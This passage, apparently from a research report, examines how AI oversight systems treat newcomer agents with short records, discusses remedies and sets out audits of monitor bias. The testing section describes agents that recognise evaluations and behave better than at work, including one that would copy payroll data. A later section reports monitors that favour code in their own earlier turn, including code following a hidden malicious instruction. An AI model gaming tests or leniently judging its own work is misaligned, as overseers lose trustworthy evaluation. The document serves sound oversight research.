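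Heavier review had therefore kept competitors out and prices up. But the barrier was the cost of approval, which averaged $75 million at the strictest level, and the regulator already knew these types of device well. Rogers's results show that demanding approval requirements can protect incumbents, but they don't show that distrust of short records does.

The studies of AI agents don't establish that early distrust keeps newcomers out for good. Each of Chu and Hou's tests of known brands ends after a single choice, and the cheap ratings that Xiong and colleagues described on ERC-8004 make an incumbent's position there less secure. Neither study tracked prices, quality or market shares over time.

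When one company owns both an old agent and a new one, a monitor can favour the old one without creating market power. Distrust of newcomers could more plausibly create market power where different developers sell competing agents and the same overseer decides which ones customers see. To support this claim, researchers would need to find established agents that kept their business while charging more than equally good newcomers, or while doing worse work for the same price. They would also need to show that this advantage shrank when the overseer gave less weight to history, since customers may stay with an established agent for other reasons, such as the expense or effort of switching.

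## What gives newcomers a fair chance, and at what cost?

Before newcomers can build a record, someone has to take a chance on them, vouch for them or test them, and each of these has a downside.

### Trying newcomers on purpose

An overseer can choose which candidates to try by ranking them on their highest plausible quality, such as the upper end of Wilson's interval. Computer scientists call this an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. The less the overseer knows about a candidate, the more extra credit the candidate gets, and this credit shrinks as results come in. A newcomer soon drops down the ranking unless its results are good.

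*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compared a UCB rule with ordinary prediction on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their CVs, and the company hired about a tenth of those it interviewed. The researchers trained both models on interviews from 2016 and 2017. The models then chose whom to interview from the people who applied in 2018 and early 2019, and learned from the results as they went.

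The ordinary model ranked applicants by the predicted chance that the company would hire them after an interview. The UCB model added a bonus:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × √((*x* − *x̄*)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (*x* − *x̄*))

Here *x* lists an applicant's characteristics, *x̄* is the average, and *V* adds up how much the characteristics varied among past interviewees. Suppose the only characteristic is a theatre degree, which 10 of 1,000 past interviewees had. An applicant with the degree gets a bonus of 0.62, and one without it gets less than 0.01. After 90 more interviews with theatre graduates, their bonus falls to 0.19. Some out-of-distribution detectors compute a very similar distance, but they use it to flag unusual inputs.

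| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Share the company would hire |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary prediction | 4.2% | 32% |
| UCB rule | 24.3% | 27% |

About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic. The UCB model had no instruction to favour them, but its inputs included race, so some of them received a bonus for being unusual. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the inputs, the Black and Hispanic share of its selections fell to 14%, still above the share among the recruiters' selections.

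Because of the selective-labels problem, the hiring rates for the two models are estimates. Li and colleagues compared the quality of the choices in three ways:

- They looked only at people the company had interviewed, and had the UCB model and a model of the recruiters' preferences each pick half of them. The company had hired 16.6% of those whom only the UCB model picked, and 6.3% of those whom only the recruiter model picked.
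- They gave more weight to interviewees who resembled the applicants each model would have chosen, which produced the rates in the table. This assumes that recruiters saw nothing useful that was missing from the data. The assumption is plausible, since recruiters worked from standardised forms and never met the applicants.
- They used the fact that applicants went to strict or lenient recruiters at random. Among people who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient, the company hired 8.5% of those with high UCB scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. That gap is smaller than its margin of error, so it adds little support.

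The UCB rule and ordinary prediction both did much better than the recruiters, so exploration doesn't explain the higher hiring rate. Exploration did give the company a far more varied set of interviewees, with little or no downside. By the end of the 16 months, the two models' choices were about equally good. The study measured whether the company hired people but had very little data on how well they did the job.

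The advantage of exploration was clearer in a simulation where one group of applicants steadily improved. The UCB model detected the improvement sooner than the ordinary model, especially if the ordinary model rarely selected that group. When a group got worse, the UCB model selected fewer of its applicants. An overseer of AI agents may face larger changes than an employer, because a new model can improve a whole class of agents within weeks.

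Companies can run such rules on live traffic as well as on old records. *Cold Start to Improve Market Thickness on Online Advertising Platforms* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment that tested a related method for new advertisements.

### Who bears the risk of a trial?

In the hiring study, the company does the extra work of giving newcomers a chance. At the estimated rates, it would need about 370 interviews to make 100 hires with the UCB rule, compared with about 310 with ordinary prediction. It would also keep what it learned from the extra 60 interviews.

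In a marketplace, the customer who tries a newcomer takes the risk, and later customers get most of the benefit. Customers therefore have little reason to volunteer unless somebody compensates them, for example with a discount. *The Cost of the Cold-Start Problem on Airbnb* models the rental market in Manhattan and estimates that making new listings cheaper relative to established ones would produce a welfare gain worth more than 8% of hosts' total revenue. But *Harvesting Ratings* warns that bad newcomers can use discounts to collect good ratings.

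AI agents allow a safer kind of trial. A company can give the same task to an established agent and a new one, compare their answers, and use only the established agent's. It pays for the computing twice, but no customer depends on the newcomer. This works well for reports and code but less well for payments or emails, because the company can't observe the consequences of an action it doesn't let the newcomer take.

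Trials also attract cheats. If every new name gets a 20-task trial, an operator with 100 names gets 2,000 tasks without earning a good record. The overseer can prevent this by limiting each operator's trials, but only if it knows who the operators are.

How long a trial has to be depends on what the overseer wants to learn. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type with over 95% probability. By simple arithmetic, 25 tasks are also enough to separate agents of very different quality. If the overseer requires 22 successes, 97% of agents with a true success rate of 95% pass, and only 3% of those with a true rate of 70%. But 76% of agents with a true rate of 90% also pass, so a trial this short is poor at separating good newcomers from slightly better ones.

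### Badges that need less history

Pallais gave novices an early record by hiring them herself. A marketplace can also help newcomers by changing what its quality badge requires. Hui, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *From High Bar to Uneven Bars*, studied a field experiment at a large online marketplace whose only badge was hard to get without a long history. The marketplace added a second, easier badge that depended less on history.

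*From High Bar to Uneven Bars* reports that after a market added a new badge, good young sellers gained customers, improved their service and more often went on to earn the top badge. But some established sellers who found high standards hard to maintain gave up the top badge for the new one and put in less effort. The overall effect on sellers' effort depends on how much history the badges in a market require. A new badge for AI agents could similarly help good newcomers and lead some established agents to put in less effort.

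According to the American Economic Association's summary of research on eBay, buyers infer worse quality from a missing badge when the badge is easy to get. After eBay made its badge harder to earn, more very good and very bad sellers entered the market, as the very bad ones no longer stood out as much. An honest newcomer too new to have even an easy badge would be in the same group as the bad sellers.

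Sellers with short records seem to gain the most from having a badge. Elfenbein and his co-authors found this on eBay UK, where badges also helped more in categories with few other certified sellers.

A badge can depend less on a seller's history if it rewards conduct that the marketplace can check directly, such as fast shipping. eBay shifted its badge towards such measures in 2016. According to the researchers who studied the change, in the American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026), eBay considered the old badge unfair because customers' reviews could reflect factors outside a seller's control. The results were mixed for small sellers. In *Designing Quality Certificates*, Hui, Jin and Liu found that sellers did just enough to meet the new thresholds and that sales became more concentrated among large sellers. A badge based on measurable conduct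 may favour the sellers best organised to produce it, who aren't necessarily newcomers.

A badge also helps only if buyers believe it. In *Melons as Lemons*, Bai (2023) randomly gave melon sellers in different markets either a cheap sticker or an expensive laser-cut label to mark their better fruit. Sellers with the laser label offered higher quality and earned more, while the sticker failed because buyers remained pessimistic about it. For AI agents, a line of text in a tool listing is like the sticker. A cryptographically signed certificate is harder to copy, but buyers still need a reason to trust the signer.

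### Endorsements from established agents

Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, propose a system called RepuLink, in which existing members can vouch for a newcomer. All reputations in the system add up to about one. Before a final rescaling, a newcomer *j* starts with

*R*ⱼ = (1 − *α*) × Σ *E*ᵢⱼ*R*ᵢ

where *R*ᵢ is the reputation of endorser *i*, *E*ᵢⱼ is the share of that endorser's total support that goes to the newcomer, and *α* is the weight that the system gives to ratings rather than endorsements.

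Suppose there are 1,000 members, so the average reputation is 0.001, and *α* is 0.5. A member with a reputation of 0.008 endorses the newcomer and three others equally. The newcomer starts at 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.008 = 0.001, which is average. If the endorser had an average reputation, the newcomer would start at an eighth of the average, and with no endorser it would start at zero.

In RepuLink, if an agent gets bad ratings, its endorsers lose reputation, their own endorsers lose a smaller amount, and so on up the chain. Good ratings raise endorsers' reputations in the same way. A small simulation included three members who behaved equally well, getting positive ratings 60% of the time. One had endorsed nobody, one had endorsed a good agent, and one had endorsed a bad agent. The member who endorsed the good agent ended with a displayed score of about 0.87, while the member who endorsed the bad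 agent ended at about 0.60.

This discourages careless endorsements, but two equally good agents can have very different scores because of their connections. A cautious member will prefer to endorse an agent whose developer it already knows. RepuLink therefore moves much of the advantage from agents with long records to agents with good connections. A large developer can use its established agents to vouch for its new ones, while an independent developer without contacts starts at zero.

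Wu and Konstantinidis tested the starting scores by adding newcomers with 50 endorsers each. The newcomer with mostly high-reputation endorsers started high, and the one with mostly low-reputation endorsers started low. This shows that the formula works as intended, but it doesn't show that the endorsed newcomers were any good. RepuLink also outperformed five other systems at ranking members of two Bitcoin marketplaces. But when that test included endorsements, the researchers counted them as part of a member's true reputation, so the test can't show whether endorsements predict quality.

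Members could also sell endorsements. The penalties make this risky if the buyer misbehaves, but a seller would lose little by endorsing a mediocre agent. Doing so would also reduce the share of support that the seller's other endorsees receive.

### A guaranteed place in the ranking

*Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) presents AgentRank-UC, a method for ranking all the agents in a market. It combines how often other agents choose an agent with how well that agent performs, and adds a baseline that keeps every agent's rank above zero so that newcomers aren't "invisible by default".

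A new agent can have a positive rank and still get almost no work. AgentRank-UC builds on PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, which usually shares 15% of the total score equally among all pages. If AgentRank-UC used the same share in a market of 10,000 agents, an agent that nobody had used would score 0.15/10,000, or 0.000015. If agents got work in proportion to their scores, this one would get only about 15 of every million tasks. But most buyers choose from the top of a list, so it would probably get none.

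Krishanamachari and Rajesh also limit how much reports from a new identity count, because a penalized agent might return under another name. The limit rises over time, or sooner if the operator puts down a deposit or proves what software the agent runs. The ranking gives a small boost to agents that report their dealings reliably, which a newcomer can start doing immediately.

Guaranteeing newcomers work would help them more than guaranteeing them a rank. Suppose the market reserves 5% of a million tasks for 500 newcomers, or 100 tasks each. If newcomers succeed 80% of the time and incumbents 90%, customers see 5,000 extra failures, or one for every 200 tasks in the market. An attacker who registered 4,500 fake newcomers would cut each honest newcomer's share to 10 tasks.

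A fixed share also stays the same no matter how good the current newcomers are. Li and colleagues tested a similar rule by making the ordinary hiring model's selections match the racial mix of each batch of 100 applicants. The estimated hiring rate fell from 32% to about 10%. They think this was because the model had to choose about one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, whether the batch contained several strong ones or none. Choosing at random among suitable agents avoids a fixed quota, but somebody still has to decide which newcomers are suitable.

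### Limiting what a newcomer can damage

An overseer doesn't have to know whether a newcomer is honest if it can limit the loss. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) does this for payments between AI agents. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to others. A buyer can pay a provider only if a chain of these trust links connects them and each link has enough unused trust to cover the payment. The system reserves that amount on every link and releases it if the buyer is satisfied or gives no clear verdict. If the buyer complains, the reserved trust is permanently lost.

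In one example, honest agents have two links to an attacker's group, each worth 10. The attacker can create thousands of identities that trust one another without limit, but honest agents can't lose more than 20 in total. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit.

A new provider gets its first link by paying a fee to a "TrustRoot", an agent the system treats as honest from the start. It can then take small jobs immediately, and its capacity can grow as satisfied buyers extend trust to it. But every link a TrustRoot sells to an attacker raises the possible loss, so the fee has to be high enough to make buying links unprofitable for attackers. A fee that high may shut out poor newcomers, as other entry fees do.

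A malicious buyer can also pay honest providers and then complain, to use up the trust that others need. Zhang and colleagues limit this damage by capping the length of each chain. With a cap of four links, each dollar the attacker pays can destroy at most three dollars of trust between honest agents. A newcomer would be especially exposed. If its only link is worth $10, a $10 payment followed by a complaint would use it up. The newcomer would keep the $10 but couldn't receive another payment until it found a new link.

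Checking a typical payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21. That is little for a $50 job, but the median payment in Ramji and colleagues' x402 data was one cent, so checking it would cost more than the possible loss.

A company can limit its own agents in a similar way. It could let a new finance agent read ten payroll records a day, rather than none, and double the limit after each week without a problem. After six such weeks, the agent could read 640 records a day, and an early mistake would have affected only a few people. However, the limit also slows down a good agent at first, and it can't keep every mistake small, since a single leaked password may open a whole system.

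### Testing instead of history

A newcomer can also show its skill before anyone relies on it. Harbaugh, Lee and Park (2024), in *From Cold-Start to Warm Reception*, studied lawyers on a legal services website who answered the public's questions for free. Answering questions shortened their wait for a first client. It took the lawyers' time, but it gave readers useful answers. An AI agent can write thousands of answers for very little money, so the number of answers would be almost no evidence of the agent's quality, and somebody would have to check whether the answers were right.

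One advantage of testing AI agents rather than people is that an overseer can run the same agent many times. If an agent completes *n* independent tests without a failure, the overseer can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such tests is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, that limit is about 0.1%. At 10 cents each, those tests would cost $300, and the overseer could finish them in a day. An agent that handled one real request a day would need more than eight years to build the same record. If an operator runs many identical copies of an agent, the results apply to all of them.

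The tests have to be varied, though, because running 30 tasks 100 times each would show how consistent the agent is on those 30 tasks but little about others. An operator can change an agent at any time, so the overseer also needs to verify which version it tested and repeat the tests after an important change.

A harder problem is that a language model may recognise when it is being tested and behave better than it would at work. Suppose an agent would mishandle 1% of real requests, but recognises 90% of tests and makes no mistakes in those. It would fail about 3 of 3,000 tests instead of 30, and the overseer would estimate its failure rate at 0.1%. Running 30,000 tests would only make the overseer more confident in the wrong estimate. Tests are harder to recognise if they use real past requests or are hidden among ordinary work, but the overseer can't be sure the agent never notices.

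Tests are better evidence of what an agent can do than of how it will behave when it thinks nobody is checking. An agent that can't write a correct payroll report will usually fail a test of that skill, whether or not it recognises the test. But an agent that would copy the payroll data for someone else may recognise the tests and pass every time. Limiting an agent's access even after it passes would reduce the damage it could do.

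The overseer also has to decide who pays for testing. If developers pay a fixed fee, large developers can afford it more easily than small ones. If the overseer pays, developers can submit many weak agents and hope that one passes by luck.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Evidence that it helps good newcomers | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned trials | Li and colleagues: real job applications, with partly inferred outcomes | The company or customers who use newcomers' work | Cheats can collect trials under new names |
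| Easier badge | Hui and colleagues: field experiment with online sellers | Sellers without a badge, and buyers if established sellers relax | Sellers may do only the minimum |
| Endorsement | Wu and Konstantinidis: starting scores follow endorsers' reputations, but nobody checked newcomers' quality | Endorsers, if a newcomer misbehaves | Favours the well-connected |
| Guaranteed rank | None that it brings newcomers work | Almost nobody | A positive rank may bring almost no traffic |
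| Reserved share of tasks | Indirect: a similar quota lowered estimated quality in the hiring study | Customers who get weaker service | Fake newcomers can take the reserved tasks |
| Limited exposure | Zhang and colleagues: losses stayed bounded in simulated attacks, but they didn't measure newcomers' success | Newcomers, through fees and small jobs | Malicious complaints can use up a newcomer's only link |
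| Tests before admission | Indirect: free public answers helped lawyers find a first client | The developer or the overseer | Agents may recognise tests or change afterwards |

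## How can the bias be measured in a working oversight system?

Before a company pays for trials, badges or tests, it should find out whether its overseer has the bias and how large it is. A team can audit a monitor, an AI judge or a reputation score in four ways:

1. Show the overseer the same case with a different author, agent name or length of record.
2. Check whether its risk estimates are as accurate for short records as for long ones.
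3. Compare how often it flags harmless cases with short and long records.
4. Let through a small random share of the low-stakes cases it refuses, and see what happens.

### Changing only the record

A team can measure the bias by showing a monitor each of, say, 500 logged requests twice, once with a year of the agent's history and once with a week of it. Both histories should have the same success rate, or the test can't separate the effect of a short record from that of a bad one. The request and the agent are the same both times, so any consistent difference in treatment comes from the record. For an anomaly detector, the team can shorten an old agent's log.

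Suppose the monitor blocks 30 requests only when the history is short and 10 only when it is long. If length made no difference, those 40 changed decisions would split about evenly, and a split this lopsided would occur about 0.2% of the time. The team should also repeat some requests unchanged, because language models sometimes reverse a decision at random.

Most experiments of this kind have tested AI judges on written work. The closest to a test of record length is *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025), which gave nine language models 252 conference papers to review and listed each paper's author as having either 100 publications at top venues or none. Depending on the model, the well-published author got the higher rating for roughly 20% to 50% of papers, and the reverse was rare. However, this is an imperfect test of record length, because having no top publications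 is a fact about an author, while an agent with no record could still turn out to be excellent.

Other experiments compared named authors with no information at all:

- Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini about ten papers. Adding an author's name and university lowered the share of rejections by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate.
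- Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose between two answers, then swapped the labels on them. The models preferred answers labelled as coming from an expert, then a human, then a language model, and put "unknown" last. With GPT-4o, swapping "expert" and "unknown" on factual answers moved its choices by 18 points.
- Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had three recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade four documents under six filenames, 152 times each. A file named after a person scored higher on average than one with no name, but typical label effects were only 0.1 to 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

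These results suggest a mild penalty for missing information, but it isn't universal. In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' study, compared with naming no author, naming even a highly ranked university led two DeepSeek models to change more acceptances to rejections than rejections to acceptances.

A bad record can have a larger effect than a missing one. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, told judges that a text was a revision and that an earlier version had received a failing score, which the researchers had picked at random. Acceptance fell by 22 points with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 with GPT-4.1, but did not clearly change with two of the Llama models. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, attached invented CVs to 500 abstracts and found that weak CVs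 lowered scores more consistently than strong ones raised them. Their detailed results may overstate both effects, because they looked for drops among the highest-scoring abstracts and rises among the lowest-scoring, and any prompt change that moved scores at random would tend to produce both. A control with an uninformative CV would have shown how much of the change was random.

#### Records of other cases, and gaps in them

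Some overseers look up similar past cases instead of the agent's own history. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a refund or insurance request along with three nearly identical past cases. Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval of the new request by about 30 to 55 points. They deliberately chose close calls, so the effect on ordinary requests would probably be smaller. An audit should therefore include a random sample of requests as well as borderline ones.

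Removing a record can also make an overseer too trusting. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges could tell if a cited document was still in force. When the study deleted the entries for some replacement documents from the publisher's record, the judges missed markedly more outdated citations than when they had only the texts. They seem to have treated a missing entry as a sign that nothing was wrong. Labelling the record as incomplete mostly fixed this for three of the four judges, but their false alarms returned. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) found the opposite effect. Agents without a summary of a partner's past work checked the partner's work far more often than agents with one.

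#### Where the effect can hide

An average can hide large effects that cancel out. Popov's Google judge scored documents labelled "Chen" only 0.05 points below those labelled "Sergey" on average, but it scored "Chen" 0.24 points higher on one document and 0.35 lower on another. Repeating the same cases would not have revealed this variation between documents, so an audit needs many different cases.

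Final decisions can also hide an effect. One small model in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' study gave the same whole-number rating to papers from higher- and lower-ranked universities in about 94% of comparisons. When the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each, the higher-ranked university won 69% of comparisons among accepted papers and the lower-ranked one won 27%. A team that logs only "allow" and "block" would miss this kind of difference, which could matter if someone moved the threshold. Asking the judge to explain its decision doesn't help much either, since the judges in Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment almost never mentioned the source labels in their explanations.

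The test should also run inside the real system. Popov found that a label naming Claude as the author raised one document's score when he pasted the text into the prompt, but lowered it when the judge opened the document as an uploaded file. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) reports a similar result for ten models acting as monitors. Telling a monitor that it had written a piece of code had little effect by itself, but placing the code in the monitor's own earlier turn of the conversation made the monitor more lenient, especially if it had just written the code. In one setting, the monitor became five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files.

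Changing only the record measures how much an overseer relies on it, but not whether that reliance is a mistake. If a monitor can't tell from a request what an agent will do with the data, a long clean record may be useful evidence.

### Checking the risk estimates

The team next checks calibration separately for agents with short and long records. If the overseer assigns a 5% risk of harm to a set of newcomers' requests and only 2% of them are harmful, it is exaggerating their risk. The exaggeration could come from a mistaken default or a deliberate penalty for uncertainty, and the team can tell which by checking the estimate before the overseer applies any penalty. Many monitors give alert levels instead of probabilities, but the team can still compare how often a "moderate" alert is correct for new and old agents.

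To measure a 2% harm rate to within one percentage point, the team needs about 750 cases with a stated risk of 2%. It also needs to know what blocked requests would have done, which ordinary logs don't record.

A calibrated overseer can still have different false-positive rates for different groups, even when it has some information about newcomers. In this hypothetical audit of 5,000 requests from each group, the monitor flags any request it rates above 5% risk.

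| Record | Stated risk | Requests | Harmful | Harmless and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1% | 4,800 | 48 | 0 |
| Long | 26% | 200 | 52 | 148 |
| Short | 1% | 4,000 | 40 | 0 |
| Short | 6% | 1,000 | 60 | 940 |

In each group, 2% of requests are harmful, but the monitor flags 3% of the harmless requests from agents with long records and 19% of those from agents with short ones. Every risk estimate is already correct, so rescaling the estimates would not help. The monitor needs information that separates the 60 harmful requests from the 940 harmless ones.

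### Comparing false alarms

A team can measure the bias by collecting cases it knows to be harmless, grouping them by how much data the overseer has on the agent or the type of task, and comparing the share flagged in each group. This shows how much more often the overseer flags harmless cases when it has little data, but not why it flags them or how many harmful cases it misses.

If the true false-positive rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *p̄* is their average, the number of harmless cases needed in each group is about

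[1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To tell a 2% flag rate from a 4% rate, the team needs about 1,140 harmless cases per group. It should expect the overseer to flag about 23 cases in one group and 46 in the other. Telling 2% from 3% takes about 3,830 cases per group. With only 300 per group, the team would miss a doubling from 2% to 4% about 70% of the time.

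The groups the overseer has the least data on are also the hardest to audit. If new agents make 1% of harmless requests, a random sample would need about 114,000 harmless requests to include 1,140 of theirs. The team can sample new agents more heavily, but only if enough of their requests exist. Adding cases from established agents helps only up to a point, because even if the team knew the established agents' rate exactly, it would still need about 480 harmless cases from new agents.

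Requests from the same agent also tend to resemble one another. Suppose the 1,140 requests come from 12 new agents, with 95 each. If the correlation between flags on the same agent's requests is 0.05, the team needs 1 + 94 × 0.05 = 5.7 times as many requests, or about 6,500 from 68 agents. Some of those agents may no longer be new by the time the team has collected that many requests.

The team can create some harmless cases itself. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested software that looks for unauthorised AI agents on company computers. The test paired an agent with a "behavioural twin" that ran the same script and made the same pattern of connections, but contacted a different service. A detector that looked only at behaviour had to flag both or neither. Similarly, the team could run the same harmless job under a new agent and an old one. But artificial jobs may be simpler than real ones,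 so they can't fully replace cases from ordinary work.

### Letting some refused cases through

A company can let through some of the requests its monitor would refuse and observe the results, whereas mortgage researchers had to infer what refused borrowers would have done.

Suppose a monitor allows 8,000 of newcomers' low-stakes requests, of which 7,950 are harmless, and refuses 2,000. The team admits a random 5% of the refused requests and finds that 90 of those 100 are harmless. Each admitted request represents 20 refused ones, so about 1,800 of the refusals were mistakes. The monitor therefore refused about 1,800 of 9,750 harmless requests, a false-positive rate of 18%. Allowing for sampling error, the rate is probably between 17% and 19%. Doing the same for established agents would show whether the monitor wrongly refuses newcomers more often.

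The sample of refused requests to let through has to be chosen at random. If reviewers picked the requests that looked safest, they would overestimate how many refusals were mistakes. As with planned trials, each operator needs a limit, because without one an attacker who made 100 refused attempts would have a 99% chance of getting at least one through. The results apply only to low-stakes requests, since a monitor that is too strict about reading calendars may be about right, or too lenient, about opening payroll files.

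### Which cases are really harmless?

The last three tests require the team to know which cases are harmful without relying on the record. If it counts an agent's requests as harmless because the agent has a long clean history, it builds the bias into the audit. Comparing average scores before and after an agent builds a record doesn't work either, because quality may change too. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had to control for accuracy because the assistant was right in 63% of the trials used to measure trust before it had a track record, and in 49% of those used after it had built a good one. Likewise, most of the AI judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) seemed to favour their own selections until the researchers controlled for quality and for how strict each judge was. Labels naming the author still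 shifted the judges' scores.

**Expert review** can cover almost any case, as long as the experts don't see the agent's name or history. Yao and colleagues had three people judge 40 requests and 20 past cases using only the written policy and the facts. The reviewers could also answer "insufficient information". Their consensus matched the case author's label on all 20 past cases. This is encouraging for decisions with clear written rules, but reviewers may do worse on unfamiliar work. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* said he usually had to trust the model when he didn't know a software library. Another felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers, although two agents can make the same mistake.

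Errors like these can create a false gap between groups. Suppose a monitor flags 2% of harmless requests in both groups, and 2% of each group's requests are harmful. Reviewers recognise every harmful request from established agents but mislabel half of those from newcomers as harmless. If the monitor correctly flags 80% of the mislabelled requests, newcomers' false-positive rate will appear to be 2.8% instead of 2%.

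Replacing the experts with an AI judge may not help. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a judge that read only the text often couldn't tell a research idea that someone had carried out from an untested one.

**Verifiable tasks** avoid most of these disagreements. Khullar and colleagues used software tests, rather than anyone's opinion, to determine whether code was correct. Models distinguished passing from failing code with an AUC of 0.99 when they rated it in a fresh conversation, but 0.89 when they wrote and rated it in the same response. However, code can pass its tests and still contain a security flaw, and no simple test can show whether an agent should have sent a confidential email.

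**Later outcomes**, such as a customer's complaint or a stolen file, show what happened. They can take months to appear, and some harm never comes to light. If a company investigates new agents more closely, it will find more of the harm they cause, so they will look worse than equally harmful established agents.

A sensible approach is to use verifiable tasks where they exist, have experts review a random sample of the rest without seeing the records, and check the experts' judgments against later outcomes. The team can also plant cases with known answers among both groups' work to catch uneven review.

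### Has anyone run this audit?

No published audit appears to apply these four tests to a monitor of AI agents, or to group a monitor's errors by the length of each agent's record. Khullar and colleagues come closest. They kept the action the same, varied who seemed to have taken it, and used test results to check the monitors' ratings of code, but they did not vary how much history the agent had. The experiments with papers and CVs tested judges of written work, and it is unclear how well their effect sizes carry over to monitors of actions.

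A company that audits its overseer will have to repeat the audit when it replaces the underlying model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that a new judge model can rank cases differently as well as score them higher or lower, so adding a fixed correction may not restore the old results. It recommends testing every new judge on the same set of cases before relying on its scores.
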